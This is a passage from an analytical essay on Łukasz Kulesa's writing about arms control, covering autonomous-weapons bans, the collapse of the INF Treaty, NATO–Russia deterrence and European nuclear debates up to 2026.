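Governments could limit what they do with a technology rather than how much of it they own. Kulesa's wording suggests this approach, since his new agenda covers the offensive use of cyberspace "against certain targets" rather than cyber tools in general. For example, two rivals might promise not to break into each other's nuclear command networks. Each would still have to detect an intrusion, work out who was responsible and decide whether the other government had ordered it.

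A state can also act alone. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, suggest that European governments consider limiting AI in their own military systems, especially in decisions about using force, to signal cooperative intent towards China. A state can do this without solving the inspection problem, but its rival cannot check the restraint and has little reason to copy it.

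Kacprzyk and Kulesa observe that arms control has restrained existing weapons much more successfully than it has prevented new ones. When a weapon is in service, both sides know roughly what it can do, how many the other has and what they would lose by giving it up. Before then, each side can hope to win the race to develop it, companies and governments conceal their work, and negotiators struggle to define something nobody has built.

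One exception dates from 1995, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on especially harmful weapons, banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had widely adopted them. The ban covered only that purpose and left militaries free to use lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons. Kacprzyk and Kulesa propose a similar division for autonomous weapons.

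### Autonomous weapons as a test case

Kacprzyk and Kulesa reject general limits on autonomy as "counterproductive" for three reasons. Air and ship defence systems in automatic mode can already choose and engage targets without human intervention, and so can some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to attack. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have small populations and armies, so large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons could help them deter or resist an attack. Companies in the region also already build unmanned systems.

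They do support a ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), meaning weapons whose targeting is not under meaningful human control. They cite moral, legal, technical and operational objections, and the concern that countries with a poor record on the laws of war, such as Russia, may be inclined to use such weapons.

"Meaningful" human control is hard to define, as three hypothetical weapons show. A ship's gun in automatic mode fires at any incoming missile. A loitering munition spends half an hour over ten square kilometres and attacks any radar it detects. No human picks the individual targets of either weapon, yet Kacprzyk and Kulesa treat weapons of both kinds as established systems. The third weapon is a group of 20 drones that needs one operator's approval for every strike. Each drone finds a target every two minutes, so the operator receives ten requests a minute and has six seconds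 for each, which is barely enough to look at the picture.

A workable definition would therefore have to specify how large an area the weapon may search and for how long, what it may attack, and whether an operator has enough time and information to refuse, rather than rest on whether a person presses a button. Negotiators could write such rules, and the ship's gun would probably be allowed because it fires only at missiles in a small space. But every number in the rules would be a compromise, and states that already own a weapon would press for limits that allow it. Kacprzyk and Kulesa do not say what limits they would set.

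Verification is harder still, because a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. The wreckage might not show whether anyone approved the attack. The operator's records might, but the attacking army would hold them. Armies would also be most tempted to cheat in wartime, when an enemy jams the radio link and a drone that needs approval becomes useless.

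A ban that nobody can verify could still shape what law-abiding armies buy, how they train and what their countries' companies export, and it could give prosecutors a rule to apply when evidence emerges. These effects would be weakest on Russia, the country Kacprzyk and Kulesa name. They make a similar point about the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, arguing that campaigns for it put pressure on democracies but cannot affect Moscow.

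A ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems could be added to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) or set out in a separate treaty. The CCW's 128 members held a UN review conference in Geneva in November 2026, and a dispute over observer rights disrupted its opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the middle of the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year.

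The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. An all-night session ended on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The members settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

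Supporters of a ban could now negotiate a separate treaty without a Russian veto, but Russia could refuse to sign it. Countries on the north-eastern flank would then have to decide whether to give up a type of weapon that their most likely opponent keeps. Kacprzyk and Kulesa call a ban "fully consistent" with the region's security interests, but they do not discuss this case.

### The European Union's role

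Kulesa suggests that the EU and its members take the lead on banning lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), promoting arms control in space and countering the spread of missiles. He also wants them to develop ideas for reducing nuclear risks, and at least to discuss how they might press Washington and Moscow to make progress or reward them for it. Of his five futures, only the new agenda lets European countries do much to shape the outcome, because they have significant capabilities in conventional weapons, cyberspace and space. In the others, the United States and Russia remain central.

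Kulesa considers an independent EU policy on nuclear arms control unrealistic. Other countries would see it as a sign that Europe had lost confidence in the United States and NATO, and it would replace NATO as the place where allies coordinate their positions. Many EU members value the alliance too much to accept that. The EU would also have to agree on its aims, although some members favour a complete ban on nuclear weapons and others rely on them for protection. Its diplomatic service would need to build expertise in negotiation, and perhaps verification, almost from nothing. Even then, the United States and Russia might not take the EU seriously.

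European governments have some leverage. They could offer Russia a review of sanctions in exchange for limits on missiles, or tell Washington that they might ask it to remove its nuclear weapons from their territory. France and Britain could offer to join later negotiations. Kulesa examines these options but doubts that governments would use them, particularly against the United States, on which many depend for their defence.

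Much of this reasoning still held six years later, although the extension of New START, his most immediate proposal, has since expired. Three EU members helped lead the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they acted as individual states within a wider group. France and Britain joined the five-power statement on nuclear war in 2022, but no European leader took part in the Shenzhen meeting.

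Kulesa assumed that Europe would follow Washington's lead, which now looks less likely. Ellison and colleagues argue that Europe is "increasingly on its own" in arms control and should talk directly to China about space, AI and hypersonic weapons, despite the risk of American retaliation. Their proposal fits most of Kulesa's argument, because it concerns dialogue and restraint in areas where he already saw room for European initiative. It would not give the EU a say over how many nuclear weapons the United States or Russia deploys.

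## NATO deterrence, Russian missiles and technological competition

While studying failing treaties, Kulesa also wrote about what NATO and Russian forces were doing near each other's borders. The European Leadership Network's papers of 2015 to 2018 treated a war that neither side had planned as the main danger. His later work gives more weight to deliberate Russian intimidation and to whether the allies would stay united under it.

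### From accidental war to nuclear intimidation

ELN's *Preparing for the Worst* (2015), which Kulesa wrote with Ian Kearns, examined one large NATO exercise and one large Russian one. The NATO exercise involved 15,000 personnel from 19 member states and three partners. The brief concluded that each side was training against the other's capabilities and likely war plans, although spokespeople described the opponents as hypothetical. It said the exercises helped to keep tensions high, but did not claim that either side had decided on war.

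NATO complained that the brief "misleadingly" put the two sides on a par. VICE News reported about 270 planned NATO exercises and 4,000 Russian ones that year. These figures support NATO's complaint on scale, although they count a small drill the same as a 15,000-strong exercise. They don't refute the brief's main point, because even a defensive exercise can alarm a rival that is unsure of its purpose.

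Kulesa extended the argument in ELN's *Towards a New Equilibrium* (2016), arguing that each side's deployments provoke new ones by the other and that an incident between their forces could escalate unintentionally. A response from the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) called several of his recommendations useful but held that de-escalation depended on political decisions, because military confrontation still served a purpose. If so, better procedures could make an accident less likely but would not end the confrontation.

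In *NATO's Evolving Modern Deterrence Posture*, Kulesa and Frear (2017) wrote that NATO was arguably deterring an attack every day, but questioned whether its approach was credible, sustainable and optimal. The European Leadership Network's 2018 report on a Russia–NATO war still identified an inadvertent clash as the most likely way for one to begin, especially in a "hybrid" crisis that mixes military pressure with other means. It added that individual allies would probably act before NATO reached a consensus, which would make the conflict harder to predict.

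In an essay on Polish deterrence in *Weapons of Mass Debate*, Kulesa (2021) writes that any crisis with Russia would unfold "under a nuclear shadow". He cites an estimate of 1,900 Russian non-strategic warheads, and notes that many of the missiles, aircraft, ships and submarines that could deliver them also have conventional roles. He thinks Western experts risk missing the larger point when they argue over whether Russia has a formal doctrine of escalating to end a war on its own terms. In his view, Moscow could choose among several tactics, and would probably make nuclear threats early to divide the allies, preferably without using a nuclear weapon.

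### How the 9M729 ended the INF Treaty

The 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8, is a Russian cruise missile fired from a mobile launcher on land. It is probably a version of the Kalibr, a naval missile of a kind the INF Treaty allowed. The United States tried from 2013 to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia denied any violation and maintained that the missile's range was below 500 km, the lower limit of the ban.

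Kacprzyk and Kulesa recount that in January 2019 Russia publicly displayed the missile's launcher, launch canister and diagrams, but not the missile itself. Washington called the display staged and insisted that Russia destroy the system. The display could hardly have settled the argument, because observers cannot tell from a canister how much fuel the missile inside it carries.

Kacprzyk and Kulesa blame Russia's violations for the treaty's collapse, but they also point to China, which was not a party and had built the world's largest arsenal of ground-launched missiles in the banned range. The Trump administration came to believe that the treaty was hampering American efforts to deter China. Russia had also complained in the 2000s about other countries' missiles. Both parties therefore had reasons to dislike the treaty apart from the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, and Russian compliance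 might only have delayed its end.

### Blocking reinforcements and dividing allies

The new missiles increased the threat to Poland and the Baltic states mostly indirectly. Russia could already hit those countries with the Iskander and other systems. It had fewer ways to strike Western Europe with conventional weapons, and land-based launchers are a cheaper way to add missiles than ships or aircraft. More missiles would let Russia cover more of the ports, airfields, command centres and storage sites that NATO would need in order to reinforce its north-eastern flank.

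Suppose NATO wants to land six brigades through three ports, and each port needs four days to unload one brigade. Unloading all six takes eight days with every port open, but 24 if missiles close two of them. The extra 16 days could be enough for Russian troops to seize territory and dare the alliance to take it back.

A threat might cause the same delay, because a government asked to open its port would not know whether the missile aimed at it carried a nuclear warhead. Kacprzyk and Kulesa fear that Russia would use such threats to "regionalise" a crisis, keeping Western European allies out while it dealt with the states under attack. They add that Washington would be less likely to mistake an intermediate-range launch for an attack on American territory, so Moscow could threaten Europe with less risk of full-scale American retaliation.

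Loss and Westgaard (2026) argue in *The Bear With The Bomb*, a European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) study, that Russia's nuclear arsenal has already constrained Western governments during the war in Ukraine. Fear of escalation made leaders hesitate to supply certain weapons, restrict how Ukraine could use them and refuse to send troops. But those leaders later supplied many of the weapons they had first withheld, so Russia's nuclear threats may have delayed aid more than they prevented it.

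Siedin and Bidochko (2026) compared 31 European donors in *Cum percepe Europa amenințările nucleare ale Rusiei. Geografia contează* and found that distance from Russia explained support for Ukraine better than a country's nuclear status or the quality of its democracy. This fits Kacprzyk and Kulesa's view that western and north-eastern allies judge the Russian threat differently. The finding does not show that nuclear intimidation causes the difference, since a distant country also has less to fear from the Russian army.

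Rethinking Security's *The dangerous logic of europeanizing nuclear deterrence* (2026) questions whether Russia's behaviour in Ukraine reveals much about its intentions towards NATO. Moscow has used nuclear threats to limit outside help for a country that no nuclear-armed state had promised to defend. Attacking a NATO ally with an American guarantee would be much riskier.

### Technological competition

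Kacprzyk and Kulesa think new technology could help the flank states hold out until reinforcements arrive. Even a small country can train people for sophisticated cyber operations against a stronger opponent, and small, cheap, mass-produced weapons could alter the regional balance. Hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, might help NATO overcome the air defences and missiles that Russia would use to keep NATO forces away.

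An invented example shows why cheap weapons appeal to a small army. If a drone costs €20,000 and one in 20 destroys an armoured vehicle worth €4 million, the defender spends €400,000 per vehicle, a tenth of what the attacker loses. If the attacker then improves its jamming until only one drone in 200 succeeds, the defender spends €4 million per vehicle and loses that advantage. A small state therefore has to keep adapting its drones as well as buying them.

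The flank countries' main worry is that Russia will invest more and move faster. They cannot match it alone, particularly in expensive weapons such as hypersonic missiles. Trying to catch up would mean raising defence budgets or taking money from modernisation programmes already under way.

The war in Ukraine has confirmed much of the case for cheap weapons. Ukraine had almost no navy, yet it used uncrewed boats and missiles to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea. But Russia also mass-produces Iranian-designed attack drones, and by 2025 it was launching hundreds in a single night. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO fighters shot some down with missiles that cost far more than the drones.

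Kacprzyk and Kulesa expected Russia's financial advantage to matter most in the costliest systems. Ukraine's experience suggests that it matters in cheap ones too, because a larger economy can build more drones. The Baltic states would have less time to adapt than Ukraine did, because they have far fewer people and much less territory to give up.

Kacprzyk and Kulesa also warn of a danger from outside the region. If rivals eroded the United States' overall military advantage, Washington might have to spend more on protecting its own population and rethink some of its promises to allies. *Shields and Spears* (2026), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, describes a similar outcome with a different cause. The 2025 US National Security Strategy prioritised homeland defence and the Western Hemisphere, which HCSS attributes to the second Trump administration's reduced desire to engage in European security.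 Extended deterrence has come under strain, as Kacprzyk and Kulesa feared, but mainly because of political choices rather than a lost technological lead.

### Why the flank distrusts arms control

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland officially support arms control but have strong doubts about it in practice. They mainly object that it could stop them from building adequate defences. Russia has more forces nearby and can bring in others sooner, so an agreement to keep forces at current levels would make its advantage permanent. Some experts have proposed a special regime for the Baltic region, with limits on heavy weapons, troops near the border and certain exercises. Kacprzyk and Kulesa object that this would also create a second class of NATO membership, with restrictions agreed with Russia.

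Russia's record of violating and leaving agreements makes these governments even more cautious. They expect that in a crisis NATO would keep to a new agreement and Russia might not. They also fear that Western European governments would offer Moscow military restraint in the north-east without their consent, as part of a wider political settlement. They point out that Russia went on modernising the forces that threatened them even when it observed its treaties.

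Kacprzyk and Kulesa accept most of this but reject the conclusion that the flank states should stay out of the discussion. Many Western European governments need arms control initiatives to keep voters' support for stronger defences. If the flank states offer no ideas of their own, other allies may launch separate "peace initiatives" towards Russia. Kacprzyk and Kulesa therefore want the four governments to work out which Russian forces they would most like to see limited, what inspections they would need and what they would give in return.

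The flank states could make some modest offers. They might brief Russia or Belarus on large exercises in more detail than the Vienna Document requires, if Russia did the same, or discuss Russian proposals for more openness about naval forces. They could also back talks between regional experts. The authors concede that none of this would change Russian policy, and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has made reciprocity harder to imagine. Their tactical argument has held up better, because European governments still debate how to deal with Moscow and the flank states still have an interest in influencing the result.

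### Banning the warheads but not the missiles

Several proposals to replace the INF Treaty were circulating by 2020. Kacprzyk and Kulesa find problems with all of them, including the one they favour.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty that includes China | American, Russian and Chinese intermediate-range missiles | China saw no benefit in limiting its large arsenal |
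| Russia's proposed moratorium | New intermediate-range missiles on land in Europe | Russia could keep deploying the 9M729, whose range it gives as under 500 km |
| Moving the 9M729 east of the Urals | Where Russia keeps one type of missile | Mobile launchers could return quickly |
| Limits on ballistic missiles only | The missiles with the shortest flight times | The United States was already developing at least two types |
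| No nuclear warheads on ground-launched missiles with ranges below 5,500 km | The warheads, but not the missiles | It needs intrusive inspections and costs Russia more |

Former senior NATO officials and others suggested banning nuclear warheads on land-based intermediate-range missiles. Kacprzyk and Kulesa would extend the ban to all ground-launched missiles with a range below 5,500 km, because shorter-range missiles such as the Iskander are also strategic weapons for the flank states. The extension would also avoid the dispute over the 9M729, since the ban would apply whether the missile's range was 480 km or 2,000 km.

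The ban would still let the United States and Russia deploy conventional missiles of any range on land. It would not cover nuclear weapons on aircraft, ships and submarines, so American bombs in Europe and the French and British arsenals could stay. It would therefore be much narrower than the INF Treaty, which banned the missiles themselves. Russia could still attack ports and airfields with conventional warheads, so the ban would do more to reduce the nuclear threat than to keep NATO's reinforcement routes open.

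Inspectors would have to show that something was absent. They might visit a base, choose several missiles and check each one with a detector. New START already let inspectors confirm that selected missiles carried no warheads and measure radiation to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear.

If four of a base's 40 missiles secretly carry nuclear warheads, an inspector who checks five at random has about a 43% chance of finding at least one. Three separate visits raise the chance to about 81%, provided that the host does not remove the warheads first. The host probably could, because the warheads are portable and inspectors have to announce their visits. Even a clean result would show only that the missiles were conventional that day, so a serious agreement would probably also need monitoring of nearby warhead storage sites. Kacprzyk and Kulesa doubt that governments would accept such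 close scrutiny of bases that also support conventional operations.

Russia has a further reason to refuse. It would lose nuclear options it appears to value, while the United States would give up nothing it wanted, because it did not plan to build nuclear versions of its new land-based missiles. In return, Moscow would gain some assurance that American conventional missiles could not be secretly converted to nuclear ones, and would be less likely to mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear attack. That would be useful in a crisis but may not make the exchange attractive.

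NATO could try to get a better deal from Russia by deploying conventional intermediate-range missiles in Europe and then offering to limit them. But Kacprzyk and Kulesa argue that the missiles that would worry Russia most, and so give NATO the most leverage, are also the most destabilising. Allies would also have to agree to host them, and Russia would try to prevent the deployment. Kacprzyk and Kulesa recommend starting with defences and existing air- and sea-launched missiles, while keeping the option of land-based ones under review.

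### Missiles and nuclear guarantees in 2025–26

Kacprzyk and Kulesa had warned that Russia might find a pretext to abandon any moratorium. On 4 August 2025, its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer felt bound by its own moratorium, citing American deployments and plans in Europe and Asia. These included conventional missiles for Germany, which Washington and Berlin had announced in July 2024. Russia had already fired the Oreshnik missile at Ukraine.

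The European Policy Centre (EPC, 2025) calculated that Russia could use Oreshnik missiles in Belarus and Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad to threaten capitals from Warsaw and Stockholm to Brussels, and perhaps Paris. According to Loss and Westgaard, Russia moved some nuclear warheads to Belarus in May 2026 and held exercises with 64,000 personnel and more than 200 missile launchers. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) sees a correlation between Russia's nuclear messages and its setbacks in Ukraine, and expects more such messages after further defeats. A verified ban on arming both missiles with nuclear warheads would now address a larger threat than in 2020, but Russia is less likely to agree to one because it uses the missiles for intimidation.

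European governments have concentrated instead on who would deter Russia if the United States did less. Kulesa was sceptical of a French alternative in 2021. He wrote that Warsaw strongly assumed, without being certain, that the United States would defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but doubted that France would come to its defence. Polish experts also worried about who might succeed President Macron. He suggested starting with small steps, such as letting allies observe French nuclear exercises, and possibly involving them in training later.

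France has since moved partway in this direction. In March 2026 Macron announced a major change in French nuclear policy. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) describes the change as an attempt to build a European deterrent before French politics can undo it. In RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*, Aylin Matlé notes that German troops are due to join a French nuclear exercise for the first time in 2026. She thinks the wider debate still lacks near-term steps and an understanding of how Europeans would respond together.

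Analysts disagree about how much Europe needs to change. In *Forum*, Kühn, Fayet and colleagues (2025), including Kulesa, call for closer coordination between Berlin, London and Paris and more consultation with other capitals. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, argues that British and French forces bear a greater burden because of the war in Ukraine, but that they can manage it. In *Europeanising NATO*, Ellison and Tielemans (2026) argue that Europeans should stop borrowing American ideas such as damage limitation, because these are illogical for smaller states concerned with defending their own territory.

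Poland's position has moved further than Kulesa expected. In 2021 he thought the country was unlikely to host American nuclear weapons, because doing so would raise tensions with Russia and prompt legal questions. Kulesa (2026) reports in *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that by April 2026 Poland had signalled its interest in joining NATO's nuclear sharing, under which allied aircraft would deliver American bombs in a war, and was discussing deterrence with France. President Karol Nawrocki had spoken of security based on "a nuclear potential", and Prime Minister Donald Tusk of preparing to act as autonomously as possible.

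Kulesa does not think these statements signal imminent change. Poland would face political, legal, military and technical obstacles to building a bomb, and doing so would damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. He writes that this would not be in Poland's interest. He nonetheless lists Poland with South Korea among countries that may be considering "hedging", which means developing the expertise and facilities for a possible weapons programme without starting one. He correctly predicted that Poland would restate its commitment at the treaty's review conference, where the Republic of Poland (2026) called that commitment "unshakeable". But a diplomatic statement is weak evidence about hedging, because a government that wanted to keep the option open would probably make the same one.

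Kulesa's emphasis has shifted from preventing an accidental clash to resisting Russian coercion, and then to the credibility of the guarantees that protect Poland. Part of the shift may reflect his assignments. The European Leadership Network studied both sides' behaviour, while his essays of 2021 and 2026 set out Poland's position and do not always make clear where he shares it. Even so, the later work contrasts considerably with his 2009 case for removing American nuclear weapons from Europe. Arms control also has a smaller role in it. In 2026 he expected Poland to support new talks that would cover non-strategic weapons and preferably include China, but he described the immediate goal as reducing risks and making stockpiles more transparent.
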